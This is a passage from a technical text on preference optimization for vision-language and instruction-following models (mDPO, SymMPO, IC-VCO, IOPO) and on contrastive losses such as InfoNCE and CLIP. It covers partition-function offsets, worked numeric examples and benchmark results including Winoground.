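A vision-language model answers a question q about an image m, so its context x consists of both. These models often *hallucinate*, which here means describing objects or details that are not in the image. Developers have used DPO to discourage this by collecting two answers to the same question about the same image and training the model to favor the more accurate one. A 2024 experiment suggested that the model was learning something from these pairs that did not require the image, even though each pair could have taught it to check its answers against the image.

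### Training with every image removed

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, trained the vision-language model Bunny-v1.0-3B on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once with only the questions and answers. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 scores answers about 96 images from 0 to 6, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

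This is the overlap gap in practice, because each pair of answers came with only one image. Suppose an image shows a red bus, the question asks its color, and raters prefer "red" to "green". A score that ranks "red" above "green" for every image fits this judgment.

More pairs of the same kind would not close this gap. In line with this, Wang and colleagues found that DPO's results on MMHalBench did not improve with more preference data.

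The experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because DPO with images raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28. That left little improvement for the images to contribute to, and a test of this size cannot detect small differences. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports that reward models trained on images and text stayed about as accurate without the images, as long as the test pairs resembled the training data. On other kinds of data, the shortcuts they had learned from the text failed. In August 2026, *Same Semantics, Different Paths* still described the imbalance between images and text as a central challenge for preference training.

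### One answer under two images

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, mDPO, keeps the answer fixed and changes the image. It pairs the original image m with a damaged version m⁻, made by randomly cropping less than 20 percent of the original. With y⁺ for the answer that raters chose, it adds the loss

−log σ(β log [π(y⁺|m,q)/π_ref(y⁺|m,q)] − β log [π(y⁺|m⁻,q)/π_ref(y⁺|m⁻,q)]).

The model lowers this loss by making the chosen answer more likely with the original image than with the crop, relative to the reference model. Ordinary preference data lack this kind of comparison between contexts. Here a rule, not a rater, supplies it by always labeling the original image as the better match.

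A third loss, the *anchor*, pushes the chosen answer's implicit reward under the original image above zero, which counteracts DPO's tendency to make chosen answers less likely. The full method adds the image loss and the anchor to the ordinary DPO loss.

The table shows results for Bunny and for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a larger model. AMBER is a benchmark of image descriptions, and its object coverage is the share of an image's objects that a description mentions.

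| Model | Training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate | AMBER hallucination rate (%) | AMBER object coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | None | 2.11 | 0.58 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| Bunny 3B | DPO | 2.28 | 0.56 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny 3B | mDPO | 2.96 | 0.42 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA 7B | None | 2.19 | 0.57 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA 7B | DPO | 2.14 | 0.65 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA 7B | mDPO | 2.39 | 0.54 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

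Bunny hallucinated much less after mDPO, but its descriptions also left out more of what was in the images. Wang and colleagues consider this loss of coverage minor. Part of the improvement could still come from caution, since a model that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong. The error rate per object also fell, from 7.6 to 4.6 percent on another benchmark, Object HalBench, so mentioning fewer objects is not the whole explanation. But a model that left out only the objects it was least sure of could show both lower coverage and a lower error rate per object.

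About half of Bunny's improvement over DPO on MMHalBench came from one of the test's eight categories, questions with a false premise about the image. The score in this category rose from 1.50 to 4.17, while the scores for questions about objects' attributes fell slightly. Questions with false premises are a good test of whether a model uses the image, because someone who sees only the question has no reason to doubt its premise.

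The two additions worked much better together than separately. Bunny's score rose by 0.22 points when only the image loss was added to DPO, by 0.08 with only the anchor, and by 0.68 with both. The image loss depends only on a difference, so the model can satisfy it while making the chosen answer less likely under both images, as long as the probability falls further for the crop. The anchor discourages this, which may be why the two work better together.

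The choice of the second image mattered less. Replacing the crop with an unrelated image gave a score of 2.81, and larger crops gave 2.92. On Object HalBench, 40.7 percent of responses contained a hallucination with unrelated images, compared with 27.0 percent with the small crops. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated images are too easy to tell apart from the original.

### What the image loss leaves open

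mDPO makes the model use the image, but not necessarily to decide which of two answers is right. Suppose β = 1, and that the reference model gives the same probabilities for an image of a red bus and for a crop of it.

| Model and image | "Red" | "Green" | "I can't tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, either image | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Trained model, original | 0.585 | 0.215 | 0.200 |
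| Trained model, crop | 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.800 |

The trained model satisfies the image loss because the implicit reward of "red" is 1.39 higher for the original than for the crop. It also ranks "red" above "green" for the original, as the raters did. But "red" is 2.7 times as likely as "green" for both images, so the model might still answer "red" for an image of a green bus. It has usefully learned that the crop contains too little information, but not that a different image can make a different answer correct. The crop appears with only one answer in training, so the double difference between "red" and "green" remains undetermined.

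Other researchers have had mixed results with mDPO. In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three models on about 5,000 examples with detailed human feedback. On average over their benchmarks, all three models did worse with mDPO than with plain DPO. DPO improved LLaVA by 21 percent, for example, and mDPO improved it by 0.2 percent. The settings may have put mDPO at a disadvantage, because they came from its original paper and included a β five times smaller than the one the researchers chose for their own method after testing several. Their method contrasts each image with three others, selected to differ from it in varied ways, and improved LLaVA by 30 percent. With three random images instead, the improvement was 22 percent, so most of the method's advantage over DPO on that model came from selecting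 the images well.

*Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) instead keeps every comparison within one image. It selects training answers that depend heavily on the image. It produces the rejected answers by altering the image so that the model can't extract much from it and falls back on what its language training makes likely. The rejected answers are therefore plausible guesses, and training on these pairs discourages such guesses. But a score that penalizes typical guesses based on their wording alone would also fit these pairs, because no pair of answers appears with two different images.

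### The partition functions that do not cancel

mDPO's image loss resembles DPO's, but the derivation behind DPO doesn't support it. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, point out that β log Z, the term that separates a reward from DPO's implicit reward, cancels only if both answers share a context. Subtracting the rewards of one answer under two images gives

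r(m,q,y⁺) − r(m⁻,q,y⁺) = u + g,

where u is the difference in implicit rewards that appears in mDPO's loss, and

g = β log Z(m,q) − β log Z(m⁻,q).

The two partition functions belong to different images, so in general g is not zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model the loss should be −log σ(u + g), but mDPO uses −log σ(u).

A loss that compares images but omits g can conflict with the loss that compares answers. Suppose "red" scores 2 and "green" scores 0 for an image of a red bus, while "red" scores 1 and "green" scores 3 for an image of a green bus. Suppose also that β = 1 and the reference model gives each answer half the time. Then log Z is 1.43 for the first image and 2.43 for the second, so their difference, g, is −1. The optimal model's implicit rewards for "red" are 0.57 and −1.43, so their difference, u, is 2. People asked which image suits "red" better would choose the red bus 73 percent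 of the time, because the true scores differ by 1. A loss without g would fit this frequency only if u fell to 1, but fitting the 88 percent preferences within each image requires u to stay at 2.

In mDPO, this conflict doesn't arise in the same form, because the rule always labels the original image as better. Both −log σ(u) and −log σ(u + g) fall as u rises, whatever g is, so both push the model in the same direction, but with different strength. Liu and colleagues show that each update is weighted in proportion to σ(−u) without the partition functions and to σ(−(u + g)) with them. When training starts, u is zero and mDPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. The full formula would give a weight of 0.12 if g were 2, and 0.88 if g were −2. Liu and colleagues interpret g as the difference in overall quality between the reference model's answers to the two images. They argue that ignoring it makes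 the model attend too much to uninformative images and too little to complex ones, although they didn't test this directly.

Nobody could calculate the missing term even if they could sum over every possible answer. Substituting DPO's formula for the reward into the definition of Z gives Z = Z, which is true for any value. Knowing the true reward would fix the value, but DPO has no separate reward, and comparisons within one image determine the reward only up to the context offset. The unknown g is the difference between two such offsets.

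Learning g as well would make matters worse, because training could then satisfy every image comparison by giving original images high offsets and crops low ones, without changing a single answer. Dropping g amounts to setting every partition function to one, as DPO's implicit rewards already do. The model can then lower the image loss only by changing its answers.

The same issue arises in other methods that contrast images. The method of Li and colleagues uses three alternative images per example, so there are three differences between partition functions to ignore. Some losses in *MCM-DPO* (2025), which trains models to write image descriptions for web pages, change the image and the answer together. The partition functions don't cancel in these losses either, and a score that doesn't depend on the image can satisfy the comparison by being higher for one answer than the other.

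### Two images and two answers

Liu and colleagues propose a method called SymMPO, which avoids the problem by adding a second answer instead of only a second image. For each image m with a good answer y, they find a similar image m′ and produce a good answer y′ to the same question about it. To find similar images they use CLIP, a network that represents images and text as vectors. The main loss is

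−log σ(r(m,q,y) − r(m,q,y′)) − log σ(r(m′,q,y′) − r(m′,q,y)).

Each difference is between two answers for the same image, so the partition function cancels just as it does in DPO. The same two answers appear under both images with opposite preferences, which supplies the overlap that the original data lacked. A score that doesn't depend on the image can't fit both preferences. If it puts y ahead of the other answer by t, the loss is −log σ(t) − log σ(−t), which is lowest, at about 1.39, when the two answers score equally. With the scores for the two buses, the loss is 0.25.

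Training doesn't determine the context offset, because each difference is between outputs for the same image. But a model that only answers questions about the images it is given doesn't need the offset.

SymMPO has another loss that penalizes the squared difference between the lead of y over y′ for m and the lead of y′ over y for m′. Liu and colleagues argue that nearly identical images should produce nearly equal leads. The algebra suggests another interpretation. Half the difference between these leads is the lead of y over y′ averaged over the two images, so the penalty pushes that average towards zero. This discourages the model from favoring one answer regardless of the image, which is the part of the score that makes text-only shortcuts possible. Liu and colleagues gave this loss a weight of only 0.0001. The full method also includes the ordinary DPO loss and anchors on both good answers.

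DPO, mDPO and SymMPO all used the same 21,400 image-question pairs for training. Models other than the ones being trained wrote the answers. One described each image in detail, and another rewrote candidate answers to agree or disagree with the description.

| Model | Training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) | Object HalBench hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
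| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 2.44 | 49.0 | 71.3 | 12.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 2.71 | 50.0 | 80.6 | 19.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SymMPO | 2.89 | 42.7 | 82.6 | 19.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | DPO | 2.65 | 45.8 | 69.2 | 15.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | mDPO | 2.93 | 43.8 | 83.8 | 20.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | SymMPO | 3.01 | 39.6 | 84.9 | 20.4 |

SymMPO did better than mDPO on every measure in the table, and both greatly improved AMBER accuracy, measured here with questions about the objects, attributes and relations in the image. Plain DPO hallucinated least in the long descriptions of Object HalBench. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the automatic descriptions used to build the training data lacked fine detail. This explanation is incomplete, because DPO learned from the same descriptions.

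SymMPO's advantage over mDPO doesn't show that partition functions are the cause, because SymMPO also has a second correct answer for each example, which contains information about the second image that mDPO never receives. Liu and colleagues gave both methods the same kinds of second image, including crops, noisy images and synthetic ones. SymMPO did better with all of them except completely black images, for which there is no meaningful second answer. Without its main loss, SymMPO still scored 2.53 on MMHalBench, while removing either the anchors or the penalty on unequal leads lowered the score to about 2.4.

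*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found a different side effect of training in only one direction, using questions where the image and text conflicted. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO on 1,834 pairs that favored the factual answer over one that followed false information in the image. The model then relied less on the image when the two inputs came in one order, but more on the text when they came in the other. The paper suggests that improving the balance consistently may require preferences in both directions. *OmniDPO* (2025) reports a similar trade-off between video and sound, where preference training on one could harm performance on the other and training on both helped overall.

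### Both images in one context

IC-VCO, introduced by Deng, Zou and colleagues in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (May 2026), makes the partition functions cancel by showing the model both images at once. The prompt contains m and m′ in random order, with an instruction to respond based on the first image or the second. The better answer is y when the instruction points to m, and y′ when it points to m′. The two answers in each comparison share a single context, made up of both images, the question and the instruction. The pair of answers still appears under two contexts with opposite preferences, but only the instruction differs between them.

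The model normally receives a single image, so Deng and colleagues also train it with DPO on each image separately. A further loss moves its preferences with one image towards its preferences with two. This loss applies only when the model ranks the answers correctly with two images and is less confident with one.

Deng and colleagues also changed how the second image is made. They used an editing model to change one detail of the original image, then changed only the matching words of the answer. Images generated from a text description often differ from the original in style and background, so a model can reject an answer because the whole scene doesn't match. The edited images averaged 94.7 on a CLIP measure of similarity, compared with 72.9 for the generated ones. The resulting 19,453 examples mostly cover the attributes and presence of objects, and only 828 cover relations between objects.

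The table shows average scores over five benchmarks. S-VCO, an earlier method, compares each of the two answers across the two images, so its partition functions don't cancel. The SymMPO results come from a variant without the ordinary DPO loss, which would have needed additional rejected answers.

| Model | Second image | DPO | mDPO | S-VCO | SymMPO variant | IC-VCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
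| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave 7B | Generated | 60.32 | 61.64 | 60.81 | 61.50 | 62.83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave 7B | Edited | 60.40 | 62.02 | 61.41 | 62.11 | 63.35 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Generated | 64.97 | 65.70 | 66.00 | 65.88 | 66.26 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Edited | 66.08 | 66.24 | 66.34 | 66.13 | 66.82 |

IC-VCO had the highest average in every row, by 0.26 to 1.24 points over the next best method. It often did worse than other methods on relations between objects, perhaps because the edited data contain few examples of them. Partition functions also cancel in the SymMPO variant, so cancellation alone can't explain IC-VCO's lead over it. Showing the model the two images side by side probably makes the relevant difference easier to find. During training, the model ranked the answers correctly more often with two images than with one.

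### How much the mismatch costs

Deng and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the mismatch directly. In the single-image setting, they compared DPO, which contrasts two answers under one image, with a version that contrasts one answer under two images. The second version scored 1.97 points lower with generated images and 0.56 points lower with edited ones. They also changed IC-VCO to compare one answer under the two instructions instead of two answers under one instruction. This lowered the score too, but by less.

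The pattern fits the theory, since the loss is smaller where the expected mismatch between partition functions is smaller. Two images that differ in one detail should have more similar partition functions than two images of different scenes, and two prompts that differ only in which image they point to should have even more similar ones.

But the experiment changes more than the partition functions. Contrasting two answers teaches the model which one to give, while contrasting two images teaches it only which image makes a given answer more likely. Training on image pairs could therefore be less effective even if both images had the same partition function. The measured losses combine this effect with that of the mismatch, so they are probably a rough upper bound on the loss the mismatch causes on these benchmarks.

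Comparing whole methods suggests that leaving out the partition functions does less harm. mDPO leaves them out and the SymMPO variant cancels them, yet their average scores differ by less than 0.2 points in all four rows of the table, and each leads in two. S-VCO is about 0.7 points behind the SymMPO variant with one model but slightly ahead with the other. Removing the anchors from IC-VCO lowered its average by 2.2 points, more than removing any other part. For these models, keeping the correct answers probable seems to have mattered more than making the partition functions cancel.

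When correct answers to both images are available, comparing the answers under each image still makes sense. These comparisons follow from DPO's derivation and determine whether the image changes the ranking. When only one answer is available, mDPO's approximate loss can work better than no contrast between images, as it did for Bunny.

### Paired instructions for text models

The same idea works without images. A complex instruction to a language model may contain several constraints, such as a word limit, a tone and a format, and ordinary preference pairs do little to train the model to attend to each one. *IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses two instructions, x₁ and x₂, that differ in some of their constraints, with a suitable response to each, y₁ and y₂. It compares two groups rather than two responses, and trains the model to prefer the matched group, {(x₁,y₁), (x₂,y₂)}, to the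 mismatched group, {(x₁,y₂), (x₂,y₁)}.

A group's score is the sum of its two rewards, so the probability of preferring the matched group is

σ([r(x₁,y₁) + r(x₂,y₂)] − [r(x₁,y₂) + r(x₂,y₁)]).

Each group contains each instruction once, so the matched and mismatched groups both contribute β log Z(x₁) + β log Z(x₂), and the subtraction removes these terms. The expression inside σ is the double difference, which no context offset can change.

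Zhang and colleagues write the loss as half the sum of four comparisons, and these don't all cancel separately.

| Comparison | Partition functions left over |
|---|---|
| y₁ over y₂, both under x₁ | None |
| y₁ under x₁ over y₁ under x₂ | β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) |
| y₂ over y₁, both under x₂ | None |
| y₂ under x₂ over y₂ under x₁ | β log Z(x₂) − β log Z(x₁) |

The two remainders cancel, so the full loss is consistent with DPO's derivation. Zhang and colleagues also describe a cheaper version for commercial use that keeps only the first two comparisons, which leaves the term β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂), as in mDPO.

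IOPO leaves more undetermined than SymMPO because it depends only on the double difference. For example, if "Yes" leads by 2 for "Is 7 prime?" and "No" leads by 2 for "Is 8 prime?", the double difference is 4. It is also 4 if "Yes" leads by 5 for the first question and by 1 for the second, although the model then gets the second question wrong. IOPO's loss is 0.02 in both cases, while SymMPO's main loss would be 0.25 in the first case and 1.32 in the second.

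This weakness may be an advantage with the data that Zhang and colleagues used. They had a language model create x₂ by adding, removing or revising constraints in x₁. If x₁ asks for a summary and x₂ asks for a summary of under 50 words, a short summary satisfies both, so labeling the longer one as better under x₁ would be unjustified. The matched group should still be preferred, because the responses are about equal under x₁ and the short one is better under x₂. If x₂ drops a constraint instead, the two responses switch roles, and the group comparison is again correct.

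Zhang and colleagues built TRACE, a set of about 119,000 training instructions with an average of 4.4 constraints each. For the first three tests, the table shows the percentage of instructions that the models followed completely, and for the last, the percentage of individual requirements they met.

| Model | Training | TRACE, several constraints | IFEval, strict | CFBench | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
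| Qwen2-7B | None | 54.5 | 51.6 | 39.1 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | DPO | 67.2 | 52.7 | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | IOPO | 68.9 | 59.9 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 52.9 | 74.3 | 35.7 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 69.2 | 71.5 | 48.1 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IOPO | 70.7 | 78.2 | 49.9 | 71.8 |

IOPO gained most on IFEval, where a program checks the constraints, and gained 1 to 2 points on the other tests. Part of the gain may come from the data, because the DPO models learned from different pairs, in which the rejected response was a deliberately worse answer to the original instruction. IOPO also used about twice as much memory as DPO and took 34 hours to train, compared with 26 for DPO.

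A second experiment kept the same instructions and responses but changed which ones the loss compared. Models trained with the full group loss averaged 66.7 for Qwen and 72.0 for Llama over eight measures. Comparing only the two responses under each instruction gave 65.2 and 70.6, so the group comparison added about 1.5 points even though both versions had the same overlap. Comparing only the same response under two instructions gave 64.6 and 70.7.

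Like those in Deng and colleagues' experiment, the last two versions differ in whether they cancel the partition functions. The one that doesn't, and so has a mismatch, did 0.6 points worse with Qwen and 0.1 points better with Llama. The version of IOPO that uses fewer resources also has a mismatch, and it scored only 0.48 points lower than the full method. For instructions that differ in a few constraints, ignoring the partition functions appears to make little difference to performance.

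A related method, from *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), builds overlap from a single pair of responses. When one response follows a constraint and the other doesn't, each is preferred in one of two training pairs, so the model learns to follow both the constraint and its opposite. The method can also use pairs in which each response breaks a different constraint, which would otherwise have no clear preferred response.

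*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes IOPO as an established approach to instruction following and notes that several newer approaches use reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. A program that counts words can check the same response against limits of 50 and 500 words, which shows how the instruction changes the verdict without anyone constructing pairs. This works only for constraints that a program can verify.

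## Contrastive learning in one direction and in both

Contrastive learning trains a network to recognize which items belong together, such as an image and its caption. Developers collect real pairs, for example from the web, and train the network to tell them apart from random pairs, without anyone having to judge which of two outputs is better.

If each comparison keeps the context fixed and varies only the output, the context offset c(x) cancels, as it does for a reward model. Preference data contain nothing about which of two images an answer fits better, but a collection of captioned images shows which images occur with each caption as well as which captions occur with each image. A developer can therefore determine the offset by changing the loss, without collecting new data.

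### Picking the true output for one context

The standard loss of this kind is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For a context x, the network receives N outputs. One comes from p(y|x), the distribution of outputs that occur with that context, and the other N − 1 come from p(y), the distribution of outputs in general. A scoring function, called the *critic*, gives each output a score s(x,y). If y₁ is the true output, the loss is

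−log [exp s(x,y₁) / Σⱼ exp s(x,yⱼ)].

With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the true output as the winner and the random one as the loser.

To find the best possible critic, suppose someone knew all the true probabilities and had to guess which of the N outputs was real. If it was yᵢ, the probability of drawing this set is p(yᵢ|x) times p(yⱼ) for each of the others. Dividing by the product of all the p(yⱼ) gives the chance that yᵢ is the real one:

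[p(yᵢ|x)/p(yᵢ)] / Σⱼ [p(yⱼ|x)/p(yⱼ)].

The loss is lowest when the critic assigns exactly these probabilities. Within each context, exp s(x,y) must then be proportional to p(y|x)/p(y), so

s(x,y) = log [p(y|x)/p(y)] + c(x).

The logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the context and the output. It is positive if the output occurs more often with this context than in general. Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning*, state that this critic is optimal for any function c. Adding c(x) to the critic multiplies the numerator and denominator in the loss by the same factor, exp c(x), which cancels. Using more random outputs doesn't help determine c, since the optimum is the same for every N.

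InfoNCE draws its random outputs from all contexts, so the same output appears under many of them, and a score that ignores the context can't fit the data. In principle, this overlap leaves only the offset undetermined.

Van den Oord and colleagues learned useful representations despite the missing offset. They trained a network on speech, with the recording so far as the context and later moments as the outputs. A linear classifier using the network's representations identified the speaker, out of 251 people, with 97.4 percent accuracy.

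### Two photos and two captions

Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of cat and dog photos, and 80 percent of each have the right one-word caption. "Cat" is then the caption for 80 percent of cat photos but only 50 percent of all photos, so its PMI with a cat photo is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47.

| Photo | Joint probability with "cat" and "dog" | PMI with "cat" and "dog" | Scores after adding 2 to the dog photo |
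|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.47 and −0.92 | 0.47 and −0.92 |
| Dog | 0.1 and 0.4 | −0.92 and 0.47 | 1.08 and 2.47 |

Both sets of scores pick the right caption for each photo and have the same InfoNCE loss. But after the shift, "cat" scores 1.08 with the dog photo and 0.47 with the cat photo, so a search for "cat" returns the dog photo. This happens with any shift above 1.39, and with a shift below −1.39, a search for "dog" returns the cat photo.

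The shift also raises the average score of real pairs from 0.19 to 1.19. Before the shift, this average equals the *mutual information*, a standard measure of how much the photo and the caption reveal about each other. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that this is why one can't calculate mutual information by averaging InfoNCE scores.

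### Contrasting contexts as well as outputs

CLIP, a network that represents images and text as vectors, is trained in both directions. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) gives CLIP's loss for a batch of image-caption pairs. One half of the loss contrasts each image's caption with the other captions in the batch. The other half contrasts each caption's image with the other images, which is the comparison between contexts that InfoNCE lacks.

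In the example, the shifted scores no longer fit as well as the original ones. When the network must pick between the cat photo and the dog photo for a caption, the average loss is 0.50 with the original scores and 0.82 with the shifted ones.

To see how much freedom remains, note that PMI is the same in both directions:

p(y|x)/p(y) = p(x,y)/[p(x)p(y)] = p(x|y)/p(x).

Contrasting captions for each image requires the score to be PMI + c(x), where c depends only on the image. Contrasting images for each caption requires it to be PMI + d(y), where d depends only on the caption. Both can hold only if c(x) = d(y) for every image and caption, so both functions must equal the same constant. *Deep Clustering with a Constraint for Topological Invariance based on Symmetric InfoNCE* (Zhang, Wada and colleagues, 2023) likewise gives PMI plus a constant as the optimal critic for the two-way loss. The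 constant doesn't affect search rankings because it shifts every score equally. In the comparison graph, contrasts between images add edges between contexts, which comparisons within a context never do.

This result depends on two assumptions. One is *full support*, meaning every image has some chance of occurring with every caption. If nobody ever captioned a dog photo "cat" or a cat photo "dog", the PMI of those mismatched pairs would be minus infinity. A critic could then bring the loss almost to zero by scoring mismatched pairs at −100, the cat photo with "cat" at 10, and the dog photo with "dog" at 3. It could also swap the 10 and the 3. Searches would return the right photo either way, but the scores would not show which photo fits its caption better. A developer who kept only pairs scoring above 5 would be relying on a level that the loss doesn't determine. Similarly, if holiday photos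 and medical scans never appeared in the same batch, each collection would have its own free constant.

The other assumption is that the critic is flexible enough to represent the PMI. CLIP's critic is fairly restricted. It computes a unit vector for the image and another for the caption, takes their inner product, and divides it by a number τ called the temperature. Every score is therefore between −1/τ and 1/τ, which already limits the offset.

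The geometry further limits an image's offset. To raise the image's score equally with every caption, its vector must move in a direction in which all caption vectors have the same nonzero component. The image can't have an arbitrary offset unless such a direction exists, and even then, moving towards it shrinks the rest of the image vector, because the total length is fixed. Suppose every caption vector has a component of 0.6 in the shared direction. An image vector with a component of 0.8 there gains 0.48/τ with every caption, but its remaining length is only 0.6, so the differences between its caption scores can be at most 60 percent as large as they could be with no component in that direction.

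A shared direction of this kind is plausible. In *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a trained CLIP model's image and caption vectors can remain in separate regions even when the model matches images to captions well.

### Ranking or classifying

A critic can also learn to classify one output at a time as real or random. With only one score involved, an offset has nothing to cancel against, so this binary loss determines the level within each context. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, compared it with the ranking loss, which has the same form as InfoNCE. They studied models of the form

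p(y|x) = exp s(x,y) / Z(x),

where the partition function Z(x) is too expensive to calculate because there are so many possible outputs. Both losses replace that calculation with comparisons to random outputs.

The ranking loss is *consistent*, which means that with unlimited data it finds the true probabilities, as long as some setting of the model's parameters produces them. Z(x) can differ between contexts because it cancels from the ranking. The binary loss is guaranteed to be consistent only under a stronger assumption. Some setting must give the right probabilities with a single constant γ in place of log Z(x), so that

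p(y|x) = exp(s(x,y) − γ).

The right-hand side must then sum to one in every context without further adjustment, which imposes one condition per context. Ma and Collins note that the number of contexts in a language model grows exponentially with their length, while the number of parameters is fixed.

A small example shows what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose one photo shows a cat and another is too blurry to identify. People caption the cat photo "cat" 80 percent of the time, and the blurry one "cat" or "dog" equally often. The model can adjust only θ, its score for "cat" with the cat photo, and the other three scores are fixed at 0. Minimizing the ranking loss sets θ to 1.39, which gives the right probabilities for both photos.

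The binary loss also depends on how much more or less common each caption is with each photo than among random captions. If random captions are "cat" or "dog" equally often, the correct log ratios are 0.47 and −0.92 for the cat photo, and 0 and 0 for the blurry one. The model can match the 0.47 by adjusting θ, but it must give the other three the same value, and the best compromise is −0.22. θ is therefore 0.47 + 0.22 = 0.69, so however much data it trains on, the model predicts that people caption the cat photo "cat" 67 percent of the time instead of 80.

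A loss that determines the offset depends on levels, so it can lose accuracy within a context when the model can't represent the levels correctly. The two-way loss has the same drawback. With this model, picking captions for the cat photo requires θ = 1.39, but picking photos for the caption "cat" requires θ = 0.47, so training on both gives a value in between.

One solution is to give each context its own adjustable level. Ma and Collins describe how Mnih and Teh proposed this for language models in 2012 but found it difficult to maintain a parameter for every context. They set all the parameters to zero instead, which worked well in practice. A large network may be able to calculate suitable levels from the context, which would make the stronger assumption less of a problem. Binary losses are still used in SigLIP, a family of models similar to CLIP that replaces CLIP's ranking with a form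 of logistic regression (*CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, 2025). Other work keeps ranking because the partition function changes, including *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2022), which models how an environment's next state depends on its current state and the agent's action.

Ryu and colleagues show that the two losses are special cases of a more general one, which adds to the ranking loss the possibility that all the outputs are random. The critic's scores must then be low enough when no output fits the context, and this removes the offset c(x) entirely. Their loss reduces to the binary loss when there is one output at a time, and to InfoNCE when the added possibility is left out. It gave much more accurate estimates of mutual information, but it didn't improve the learned representations on later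 tasks. Determining the offset therefore seems worthwhile when someone needs the level of the scores, but not as a way to learn better features.

### What Winoground measures

In theory, two-way training is enough to pick images for captions as reliably as captions for images. *Winoground* (2022) introduced a test that measures the two abilities separately. Each example has two images and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in a different order, in the manner of "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". A model scores all four combinations, which gives three results:

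- The text score is the percentage of examples in which the model picks the right caption for both images.
- The image score is the percentage in which it picks the right image for both captions.
- The group score is the percentage in which it does both.

An offset that depends only on the image can't affect the text score, but it can greatly lower the image score by making the same image rank first for both captions. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports a large difference between the two scores.

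| Model | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP | 31.25 | 11.00 | 8.75 |
| SigLIP 2 | 37.25 | 13.25 | 10.75 |
| SigLIP 2-Giant | 38.75 | 17.00 | 13.25 |

All three models were trained with losses that contrast images as well as captions, yet their image scores are well below chance. A model that had learned nothing about the images would not be expected to score below chance. This is probably because one image often scores higher than the other with both captions. Two captions with the same words have similar vectors, so an image that fits one well usually fits the other almost as well. The difference between the images then outweighs the small effect of word order.

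This doesn't contradict the theory, which describes an optimal critic. For that critic, the effect of word order would be large enough to reverse the choice of image. But two captions that differ only in word order would rarely appear in the same random batch, so training provides little pressure to learn that effect.

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score underestimates what models can do. They propose counting an example as correct if the two right pairs have a higher total score than the two wrong pairs:

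s(x₁,y₁) + s(x₂,y₂) > s(x₁,y₂) + s(x₂,y₁).

This is true exactly when the double difference is positive, so offsets that depend only on the image or only on the caption have no effect.

| Model | Group score | Correct matchings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 16.7 | 50.0 |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25 | 60.00 |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25 | 67.00 |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.00 | 69.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 91.38 |

The matching results confirm that CLIP and SigLIP extract some information from word order that the group score misses. But random scores would get half the matchings right, so CLIP-B16's 60 percent is what it would get if it matched 20 percent of the examples reliably and the rest at random. Its low group score therefore comes from both weak sensitivity to word order and large differences in level.

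Zhu and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1 surpasses people, whose estimated score is 85.5. But that figure is for the stricter group score, which requires all four choices to be correct. Anyone who achieves that also gets the matching right, so people's matching accuracy would be at least 85.5 percent and probably higher. Zhu and colleagues respond that a model can convert correct matchings into correct group scores by training on its own matchings during the test. This works only if it is known in advance that the two images and two captions form exactly two pairs, which someone searching a photo library with one caption wouldn't know. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 rather than the newer GPT-5 because GPT-5 didn't provide the probabilities they needed to calculate scores.

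Some failures on Winoground have nothing to do with matching words to images. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5 percent of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5 percent had unusual or nearly ungrammatical text.

### Comparisons that cancel both offsets

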